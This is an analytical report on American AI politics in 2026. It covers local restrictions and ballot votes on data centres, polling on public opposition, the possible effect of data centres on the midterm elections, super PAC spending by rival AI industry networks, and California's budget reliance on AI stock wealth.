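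The company also asks for tax relief, and officials often agree for fear that another county will offer more. Miklian cites research showing that states and towns have often paid companies to choose a location they had already chosen. In those cases, other taxpayers bear the cost of the relief and get nothing for it. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, puts the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres at nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

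Contracts for land and electricity determine whether ordinary customers pay for the new power lines and plants that a data centre needs. If a utility spends $500 million on them and recovers the money over 20 years from 500,000 households, each household pays $50 a year before interest. If the data centre pays the whole $500 million, the households pay none of it, and their bills can fall if the data centre also contributes to the upkeep of the existing grid. Supporters and opponents of data centres can therefore both cite real cases.

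Residents usually learn of a project around the time it is announced, and by then the company has spent money on the site and officials have made promises. Local news makes some difference. Miklian found that in counties with at least three news outlets, journalists had reported on 60% of first projects by the month the projects entered his records, compared with 40% in counties with fewer outlets. In 15 counties, journalists had also reported the date of a hearing or vote, typically 12 days ahead.

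A permit gives the developer the right to build under the rules in force when officials issue it, so a moratorium that a council adopts a month later may not apply to the project. At hearings, the industry's most effective advocates are often members of the building trades unions. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*, writes that they often come to answer complaints in person, which technology executives rarely do. The unions have good reason to support the projects, as national union leaders told him that their ranks are growing faster than they have ever seen, and technology companies are putting millions of dollars into training.

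Most of the construction workers leave once the data centre is running. The county collects whatever property tax it has not waived, and the neighbours live with the noise and the demand for water. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border, farmers and ranchers fear for their water rights in a state short of rain. Local government gains an advantage at this stage because a company cannot move a finished data centre, but officials who have already signed a long tax abatement will find that advantage hard to use.

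### Why the threat to leave is weak

A company that dislikes a county's terms can threaten to build somewhere else, but the threat works only if the county wants the project.

Suppose a data centre would pay a county $10 million a year in tax after the abatement. Officials who think only of the budget would give up almost all of that to keep the company from leaving. But suppose they also count the noise, traffic and strain on water, which residents would pay $12 million a year to avoid. The county would then be $2 million a year better off if the company left. Miklian makes the same point, that officials who want to keep a facility out have won when the company leaves.

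In principle, the company could change the result by paying residents a little over $2 million a year. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports polling that casts doubt on this, and concludes that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. People who think a project would spoil the place they live may refuse any payment a company would be willing to make.

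The threat still matters to people who gain from construction and to counties that badly need revenue. Companies can also appeal to the state legislature, which can overrule a council. Miklian found 438 state bills on data centres, nearly all of them active in 2025 or 2026, so the dispute over who decides already involves the states as well as the counties.

### The 603 restrictions

Miklian gathered 2,191 data centre projects from four public sources and matched them with local restrictions in all 3,222 American counties and their equivalents. Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 counties, about one in seven, adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026.

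More than half of the 445 counties (256) had no recorded project. Miklian thinks their councils wanted rules in place before any company arrived. Some may have been reacting to an approach that never reached the public record, because companies search for sites privately. Counties with a recorded project were still nearly three times as likely to adopt a restriction (27% against 10%).

After a company announced a project, councils that adopted restrictions tended to do so quickly. In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction. After an announcement, the monthly rate was 0.89 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.25). The increase was 1.76 points a month for the first six months, 0.38 for the next six and 0.49 after that. Over the first six months, that would add up to about one extra county in ten adopting a restriction.

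Restrictions may also spread from place to place. Linn County, Iowa, paused new applications in the summer of 2026. Seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, adopted its own pause after residents learned that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Miklian estimated that a county was more likely to act when a neighbouring county with the same opposition group had just done so, but the estimate rests on five cases and could be due to chance.

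It is much less clear whether restrictions stop construction. Miklian compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement with 788 other projects.

| Projects | Number | Under construction or built by October 2026 | Gap after adjustment for announcement month and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | comparison group |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | −7.9 points (−16.8 to +2.0) |
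| Early restriction, opposition on record beforehand | 71 | 17 (24%) | −1.4 points |
| Early restriction, no opposition on record beforehand | 39 | 1 (3%) | −20.2 points |

The raw gap of 31 points is misleading because companies announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026 and had little time to start building them. Comparing projects of similar age and size cuts the gap to 7.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the restrictions may or may not have had an effect.

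Miklian had expected the largest gap in places where residents organised first, and found the opposite. He suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to oppose but also exempts the project from a pause on new applications. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centres in March 2026 and let two projects already in the permit process continue under the old rules. Recorded opposition may therefore be a sign that a project was already far along.

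The order of events also weakens the case that restrictions stop projects. Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects. Ten of those cancellations came before the restriction and six came in the same month, so a restriction clearly came first in only eight. The count of restrictions also has weaknesses, since the inventory's compilers marked 234 of the 603 for further checking, and one city's ordinance is enough to put its whole county on the list. Miklian's conclusion that communities do best when they act early is sensible, but his construction figures support it only weakly.

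### Forty-two questions on the ballot

Miklian found that voters in 39 local jurisdictions across eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centres on November 3, 2026, and sided against development on all 42. The vote against development ranged from 60% to 88%, with a median of 77%. Of the 38 jurisdictions that he could match with presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, almost 80% voted against development. In Granville, Ohio, which Kamala Harris had carried easily, 82% did.

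Other counts differ slightly. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) both report 41 measures and one win for data centres. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the left-leaning media group More Perfect Union, reports that 44 of 47 measures passed, but also that all but one passed and that officials were still counting eight. The conservative group Humans First counted 46 of 47 passing.

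Differences in definition probably explain most of the disagreement. Miklian included only questions specifically about data centres, and he counted four separate rezoning votes in Wilmington, Ohio, as four questions. He also scored results by which side won. Thirteen of his 42 questions asked voters to approve or endorse development, so a tally of measures that passed would count the restrictive side's wins on those questions as losses. Even the lowest published score, 44 of 47, is 94%.

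These votes are weaker evidence of national opinion than their margins suggest. Slade and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes across all the measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 each. Ohio had 21 of Trapnell's 41 measures and Illinois had seven, and questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. The votes are still good evidence that the opposition crosses party lines, since many votes for restrictions came from towns that Trump won by wide margins.

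### What people object to

National opinion turned against data centres within a year. In September 2025, a Heatmap poll cited by Brookings found 44% in favour of them and 42% against. By March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup they opposed building one in their area (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local projects had risen 12 points since February and March. The Annenberg result is the best evidence of a real change because it comes from one organisation's repeated surveys, while Heatmap and Gallup asked different questions.

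Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports an early 2026 poll in which half of respondents backed building more data centres in the country. In a later Politico poll, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed one within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Both shares were well below Gallup's 71%. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, only 14% were willing to live close to one.

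*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes the most careful study of people's reasons for supporting or opposing data centres, a Harvard survey that YouGov carried out in November 2025. The survey asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a large facility in their area and how it would affect five things, including electricity prices, pollution and quality of life. Two thirds thought a data centre would raise electricity prices, and nearly as many thought it would create long-term jobs. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centres scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for e-commerce warehouses.

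People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data centre than people who expected higher ones. About half of that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for other beliefs. Beliefs about quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. But someone who dislikes a project is likely to say it would make life worse, so that answer may partly reflect the opposition it is supposed to explain. The survey was also conducted before most of the shift in opinion.

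Online arguments are similar, but more of them concern secrecy. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts by their stance on data centres. Posts against outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1. Of the opposing arguments, 43% concerned resources such as water and power, 34% concerned how companies and officials chose sites, including secrecy, 13% expressed general political opposition, and 8% concerned corporate accountability. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, but their complaints about process are consistent with how these deals are made, since residents are the last to be told.

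### Whether data centres decided the midterms

In several November elections, voters seemed to be rejecting data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium, defeated Governor Greg Abbott and became the first Democrat to win the office since Ann Richards in 1990. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reports that the Democrats elected governor in Ohio and Georgia had also promised moratoriums. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darlene Graham, one of the largest recipients of the AI industry's money, with advertisements that tied Graham to data centres and to President Trump. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate by defeating Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers".

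Newsweek's evidence was that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeat was clear the next day had "booster" scores on AI. Two of the five defeated Republican senators also had such scores. Newsweek's Senate figure of 60% also counts Graham, because of the donations Graham received.

The House figure means little unless we know what share of Republicans overall were boosters. If 80% were, the chance that 15 members picked at random would include 13 or more boosters is about 40%. If only half were, the chance is about 0.4%. Newsweek did not report the share, but congressional Republicans on average leaned towards the booster end of its scale on data centres, so boosters were probably common. The list also stopped early. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, puts the Democrats at 259 House seats by November 6, 44 more than they won in 2024.

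A swing that large has many causes. Garofalo (2026) thinks that data centres mattered, but *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* begins with high prices, the war in Iran and the usual losses of the president's party. Democrats already led national polling by more than six points before the autumn campaign, according to RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*. The location of projects cannot explain much of the House result either, since companies had data centres planned or under construction in 58% of the competitive districts that Allen and Baustin examined and in 53% of all districts.

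In some races, Republicans attacked Democrats over data centres. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* describes how Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, called his opponent "data center David Crowley". In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity accused Governor Josh Shapiro of rolling out the red carpet for developers. Democrats won both governorships, which suggests that data centres were not decisive on their own, although Shapiro's win is weaker evidence because he had tightened his rules before the vote.

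Opponents of data centres have had mixed results in primaries, where voters choose a party's candidates. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary after promising to "stop data centers". Heatmap News reports that in North Carolina, a Democrat and a Republican backed by AI companies beat rivals who were more critical of local projects. Slade and colleagues list at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had called for a federal moratorium, but they do not count those who called for one and lost.

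Exit polls confirm that data centres were on voters' minds. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on the finding that most voters called them a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that they were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

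The best attempt to measure an effect on voting comes from Humans First, which campaigns on AI safety. The group compared 1,540 counties in 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Counties with large data centres moved 2.2 points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same state, and this was true in 14 of the 16 states. But companies may prefer fast-growing counties near cities, which could have swung further for other reasons. A stricter comparison covered counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points and where companies had only proposed a project. The gap there was 1.1 points after adjusting for past voting, population, race and rural or urban character.

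In strongly Republican host counties, the Republican vote total fell by 1.1% more than elsewhere, while the Democratic total did not change significantly. That suggests some Republicans stayed home and few switched sides. Humans First, which has an interest in the result, says its findings show an association, not a cause.

If the effect is real, it is about as large as the China shock's effect on presidential voting, which was also about one point between more and less exposed counties. If host counties cast 60% of a state's votes, a shift of 2.2 points there would move the statewide result by 1.3 points. That could decide a close race but not produce 259 House seats. Comparing counties would miss voters who reacted to statewide advertising or power bills without living near a data centre, so the full effect could be larger. Data centres probably added to the Democrats' margin in some places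 but decided few races by themselves.

In August, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee privately warned AI companies that a defeat for Husted could weaken support for data centres nationwide. Republican candidates had already begun to change position by the time Husted lost. Mike Rogers, for example, called for a one-year moratorium during his Senate campaign in Michigan. Incumbents who think their colleagues lost their seats over the issue have reason to change position too, whether or not they are right.

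State policy had also started to change before the election. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large new data centres, the first statewide moratorium. Abbott paused new connections to the Texas grid during an audit and promised to end the state's tax break. Slade and colleagues say that the six incoming governors who favour moratoriums could threaten 41% of the American data centres awaiting construction. That figure is an upper limit, because a governor may lack the legal power to impose a full ban or may settle for tougher conditions.

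### The case for hosting

Supporters argue that data centres bring overdue growth and tax revenue to stagnant regions (Fortune, 2025) that have few other offers of investment. Trump has said that if he were a governor or mayor he would want one, because the jobs and the taxes are "just enormous". He also sees data centres as essential to staying ahead of China, but the local argument does not depend on that. Where a county has not waived the taxes, one site can pay for a large part of its budget.

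Data centres also bring real jobs, at least during construction, and skilled trades have had few booms like this one. About two thirds of Americans who support data centres cite local economic benefits, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*, which draws on Gallup. Most people in the Harvard survey also expected growth and long-term jobs, and fewer than one in ten thought a data centre would hurt either.

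Supporters say the electricity problem can be solved. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have signed a White House pledge to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades that their projects need. If they do, the $50 a year in the earlier example falls to zero. Until regulators write the pledge into contracts or utility rates, customers have to trust the companies to keep it.

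Supporters can also point out that one county's refusal does not stop AI. The company builds somewhere else, the county loses the tax revenue, and its residents face the same changes to their jobs and the same risks from dangerous models as everyone else. This argument weakens as restrictions spread, because companies then have fewer good sites and must offer better terms to get them.

### From hostility to safety rules

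Brookings suggests that people fight data centres partly because they cannot fight AI itself. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, similarly told Mansoor that voters had found a tangible way to strike back at technology billionaires. If so, safety advocates might hope that the same voters would support testing and audits.

The reasons people give only modestly support that hope. The Harvard survey found that people judged data centres as they would any large industrial project, by their effect on the area. None of the four main groups of arguments that Koyama and colleagues identified centred on the dangers of AI models. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a public that separates its view of AI from its view of data centres, so people who use chatbots can still oppose the data centres that run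 them.

Other evidence suggests a wider unease. In the poll that E&E News reported, support for data centres fell when the question described them as part of a push by Trump to develop AI. The question mentioned both Trump and AI, so the drop could reflect feelings about either. Americans also grew more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). But people who worry about the environment may want rules on water and power without having a view on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

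In Congress, views on data centres are a poor guide to views on AI safety. Newsweek's scores put the parties far apart on data centres but close together on safety, so replacing a Republican with a Democrat would probably change a seat's position on data centres much more than its position on safety. The research on clean energy subsidies similarly found that liking a local industry was separate from wanting rules on emissions.

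The backlash could still help safety rules indirectly. Members who won by attacking technology companies risk little with their own voters by supporting audits, and companies fighting over permits in dozens of states may accept a national safety law to win back some goodwill. Groups such as Humans First, which works on both data centres and AI safety, are trying to persuade conservatives that the two issues belong together. Their audience already distrusts the companies, though its clearest demand has been to keep data centres out of the county.

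## Campaign money from the AI industry

Anyone in the country can pay for advertising in a congressional district, even though only its residents can vote there. In 2026, AI investors and executives on both sides of the argument over safety rules spent tens of millions of dollars on races far from their own offices.

### Who pays

American law limits what one person may give directly to a candidate for Congress, currently to $7,000 across the primary and general elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it gives them nothing and does not coordinate its spending with their campaigns. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits, traces the growth of super PAC spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision.

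Super PACs must name their donors, but many nonprofits that spend on politics do not have to. These nonprofits can also give money to a super PAC, whose filings then show only the nonprofit's name. Americans call political money from undisclosed donors "dark money". Both of the main AI networks include a nonprofit of this kind.

The larger network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker, lists $80.8 million in disclosed donations. Four people gave $75 million of that, or 93%: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Andreessen's $25 million would cover the maximum legal donation to each of more than 3,500 candidates.

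Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and the firm of Ron Conway, a smaller donor, are all Bay Area businesses. Joe Lonsdale, another backer, is based in Austin, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The eight candidates on whom the network spent most account for more than half of its spending, and they ran in New York, Illinois, South Carolina, Louisiana and Utah, not California.

Voters in those places may not know that the AI industry is involved. In Texas, American Mission, the network's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the House candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement never mentioned AI, and Gober won his primary.

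### Two networks from one hub

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override stricter state laws. It backs Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. In October it added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres.

Public First has the same two-party design and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the group's nonprofit, but stipulated that the money cannot be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's own grants therefore should not have paid for the $3 million campaign supporting Scott Wiener in San Francisco.

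Other people connected with Anthropic did give money for elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* lists two Anthropic researchers and others from the Bay Area's AI safety community among the donors. By its calculation, undisclosed donors other than Anthropic gave at least $5.5 million through the nonprofit.

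Anthropic's restriction still leaves room for some political advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* describes a Public First Action advertisement that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so the tax authorities might not count it as political activity.

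The two networks are closer on policy than their spending suggests. Both accept some rules for AI and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). They differ most over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, wants one national framework. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, has fought attempts to cancel state laws but says that override would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

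The simple model, in which a hub resists safety rules because it loses from them, cannot explain why people close to Anthropic and people close to OpenAI paid for opposite campaigns. Both companies are in San Francisco and earn their money in much the same way. Some donors may care more about the danger from AI than about the value of their shares, and critics of Anthropic suspect that it favours rules that would help its business. In either case, we can infer from a district's high share of AI's gains that people there have a strong interest in AI rules, but not which rules they want.

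Donors in the hub may still work together on other questions. Both networks' donors earn their living from AI, so they would probably unite against a law that stopped companies from building larger models.

### What the totals count

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, as cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The total includes spending by both camps but leaves out state races, where Meta and Google have funded their own super PACs, and most of what the nonprofits spend on persuading the public.

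| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs, both camps, on 68 seats in Congress | Sataua |
| $37.6 million | Leading the Future's part of such spending, in 50 races | Citation Needed |
| $80.8 million | Disclosed donations to Leading the Future's super PACs | Citation Needed |
| Over $200 million | What both networks say they have raised, nonprofits included | CNBC |
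| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups | Campaign Legal Center |
| $140 million | Advertising against data centres by Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups | Newsweek |

The networks' own fundraising totals are much higher than the disclosed ones, partly because nonprofits do not report their donors. The networks' totals also include money that cannot be spent on elections, such as the $20 million that Anthropic had given by early July, when CNBC reported the totals.

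Spending totals for each camp depend on how each source classifies the groups. By late June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Four months later, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $21 million from AI-sceptic groups and $29 million from pro-AI ones. Cumulative spending cannot fall, so the two counts must classify some groups differently.

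The $140 million total is broader than the $79 million because Newsweek included candidates' own campaigns as well as outside groups. The advertisements attacked data centres, which had become unpopular mainly over electricity, water and secrecy, so few can have been about testing AI models. The comparison still gives some idea of scale, as the industry's super PACs had less to spend than politicians who had found that attacking data centres won votes.

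Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### New York's 12th District

Nearly 30% of the $79 million went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores was running for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers. Leading the Future supported the final version of that law. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version, according to CNBC.

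Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him through Think Big. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen added nearly $2 million through a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into the race to support his former aide Micah Lasher.

Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supports a moratorium on data centres. He told both AI camps on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

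Leading the Future therefore helped defeat one advocate of safety rules, if it had any effect, and the district chose another, Lasher, who had been the favourite. Nathan Calvin, of the safety group Encode AI, argues that the attacks backfired. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and lost by a few thousand votes. Calvin is a partisan in this dispute, and the $17 million spent on Bores's side must also have helped make Bores known.

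The spending may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show what happens to legislators who pursue AI regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First wanted to show that it would stand by them. If so, the result in Manhattan mattered less than what a state legislator in Ohio or Colorado concluded from it. At least one legislator was not deterred by the spending. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI bill, attacked AI money in his campaign and won a seat in the state senate.

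### South Carolina

The industry spent more to support Senator Graham of South Carolina than any other candidate in a competitive November race. Graham, a Republican, had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. American Mission and Building the Future spent about $4.8 million supporting her, by Sataua's count. Citation Needed has since raised the figure to $5.2 million.

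At a debate in August, Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the phrase. A Democratic-aligned group then ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were bankrolling Graham's campaign to escape regulation. A New York Times/Siena poll in late October showed the candidates tied at 48%. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

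The donations may have come because Graham was already in trouble, so they did not necessarily cost her the seat. Rouhandeh describes an industry rushing to save its remaining allies. Democrats also gained ground across the country, and Andrews campaigned on living costs and the war in Iran as well. The race does show that opponents can use a donation against a candidate once voters know about it and dislike the donor. Gober's advertisement in Texas avoided that risk by not mentioning AI.

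### Why win rates prove little

Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by early July, of whom 25 had won their primaries and one had lost. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 races. Neither record is strong evidence of the networks' influence, because they mostly support incumbents, and incumbents usually win.

The best example of the problem is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. A spokesman said that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and ten of the 18 competitive races.

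If Fairshake's money had no effect and each competitive race was a coin toss, it would still have expected to win the same 74 uncompetitive races and about nine of the 18 competitive ones, or 83 of 92 (90%). A group could build an impressive record by giving small amounts to candidates who were going to win anyway.

Losses can also give a misleading picture of the money's effect. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the side backed by crypto or AI groups had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. Most of those nine candidates were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party, and some might have lost by more without the money.

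Ohio is a useful check because the same candidate ran twice. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024. He won in 2026, although crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, the most the industry has ever spent on a race.

The economist Steven Levitt made a similar comparison systematically in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994). He looked at House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal appeal stayed roughly constant while their budgets changed. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, added less than a third of a percentage point to a candidate's share of the vote. South Carolina has seven House districts, so $4.8 million comes to about $690,000 per district, or perhaps $270,000 in 1990 prices. By Levitt's estimate, that would add less than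 one percentage point, which is short of the 2.2 points Graham needed.

Campaign spending may work better in primaries than in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. It found effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. By Sledge's count, the AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. They were partly retreating from public anger, but primaries were also where the money had the best chance of working.

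### What the money buys in Congress

Donors hope to influence what members do in office as well as who wins elections, but researchers have had trouble showing that contributions change how members act. Members who receive an industry's money tend to vote its way, but donors choose people who already agree with them. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes away from what the donors wanted. Members' party, ideology and constituents explained nearly all of how they voted.

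Much of the money goes to whoever holds office. In *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (2014), Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall compared parties that had barely won a seat with parties that had barely lost one. Winning raised a party's share of donations at the next election by 20 to 25 percentage points, mostly because interest groups that wanted access switched to the winner. Heavily regulated industries switched more than others. AI companies expect regulation soon, so they have a strong reason to shift donations to the Democrats, who take control of the House in January.

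The evidence that donations buy access is stronger. Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members who had given to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when their office had been told. Access matters more for AI safety than for most subjects, because few legislators can judge whether a reporting threshold or a testing requirement makes sense, and they will rely on whoever explains it to them.

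Most of this research concerns direct donations, which the law keeps small. An $8 million campaign against one candidate could also change the votes of other members of Congress who fear being targeted, even if no money is ever spent for or against them. A study that compared members who got money with members who didn't would miss that effect. The crypto industry offers the most suggestive case. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and Congress then passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted. But President Trump and the Republican majority also favoured the law, so the threat of Fairshake's money may have added little.

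The threat was also more credible then. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from lawmakers' fear of it, and they have less to fear now that Brown is back in the Senate. Leading the Future has $20 million left, and two well-known races did not go as it hoped. Members voting on a safety bill can also expect Public First to spend money on the other side.

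## Why states with the most AI wealth passed the first safety laws

California and New York passed the first two American laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI models. California has most of the frontier developers, and New York has many of the investors who finance AI. If legislators protected their states' AI gains, these two should have been among the last to act.

### How AI shares feed California's budget

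California's tax revenue depends unusually directly on the share prices of AI companies. Personal income tax brings in nearly 60% of the general fund, the state's main account, according to the California Department of Finance's *Revenue Estimates* of January 2026. The state taxes profits from selling shares as ordinary income, at rates from 1% to 12.3%, plus another 1% on income above $1 million. The top 1% of earners, who filed about 176,000 tax returns, paid 37% of the state's personal income tax in 2023 and 50% in the boom year of 2021.

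Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are shares promised in instalments. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, explains that the state taxes each instalment as wages, at the share price on the day it arrives. If an engineer receives 1,000 shares at $200 each and the state takes 10%, it collects $20,000. If the price rises to $300 before the next 1,000 shares arrive, it collects $30,000, though the engineer has had no pay rise. An employee who keeps the shares and later sells them for more also owes tax on the gain.

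In December 2026, *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), the office's commentary on revenue, put the tax from stock pay at ten large technology companies at about $14 billion a year. That is 13% of the income tax that employers withhold, or about $360 per Californian. The state's biggest technology companies also sell phones and advertising, so not all of this money comes from AI, but the office attributes the rise in stock pay to the AI-driven boom in their share prices. The figure leaves out Anthropic, whose IPO brought in about $1 billion in November.

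The $1 billion is a modest sum for Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion. Facebook's flotation in 2012 brought California $1.3 billion at a valuation of $104 billion, according to The Next Web, or about 19 times as much per dollar of value. The comparison is rough, because the $1 billion covers only one month of withholding. The Next Web attributes the difference to companies letting staff receive and sell shares long before a flotation, and to rich shareholders borrowing against their shares instead of selling them. The state has therefore collected some of the tax already and may wait years for the rest.

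*The 2026-27 Budget* (2025), from California's Legislative Analyst's Office, attributed double-digit growth in income tax to enthusiasm about AI and raised the office's revenue estimates by $11 billion over three budget years. The state still faced a gap of almost $18 billion, partly because its constitution sends much of any extra revenue to schools and reserves. In May 2026 the office forecast $25 billion more revenue over three budget years than the governor's January proposal had assumed, almost entirely because of AI and the stock market. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom's last budget relied on this money to delay cuts to healthcare.

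This revenue can fall quickly. Taxes on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets, brought California's general fund $36 billion in 2021 and $12.7 billion in 2023. Major stock market falls have cut income tax revenue by 30% for three years. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) describes the present boom as a probable bubble. It forecasts a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28, and annual deficits above $30 billion if the market crashes in 2027. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, therefore has good reason to worry about anything that might frighten AI investors.

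### Virginia and Texas earn from buildings

Virginia and Texas have more data centres than almost any other state, but their governments gain from AI differently, mainly through property tax that goes to counties. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres generated 38% of general fund revenue in 2025, and the county was able to propose a lower tax rate for homeowners (Mary Scott Nabers, *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure*, 2025). Neighbouring Prince William County's budget proposal expects $549.7 million from data centres in the 2027 financial year, about 28% of its general fund tax revenue (Potomac Local, 2026). That is roughly $1,100 per resident, three times what Californians get per head from technology companies' stock pay.

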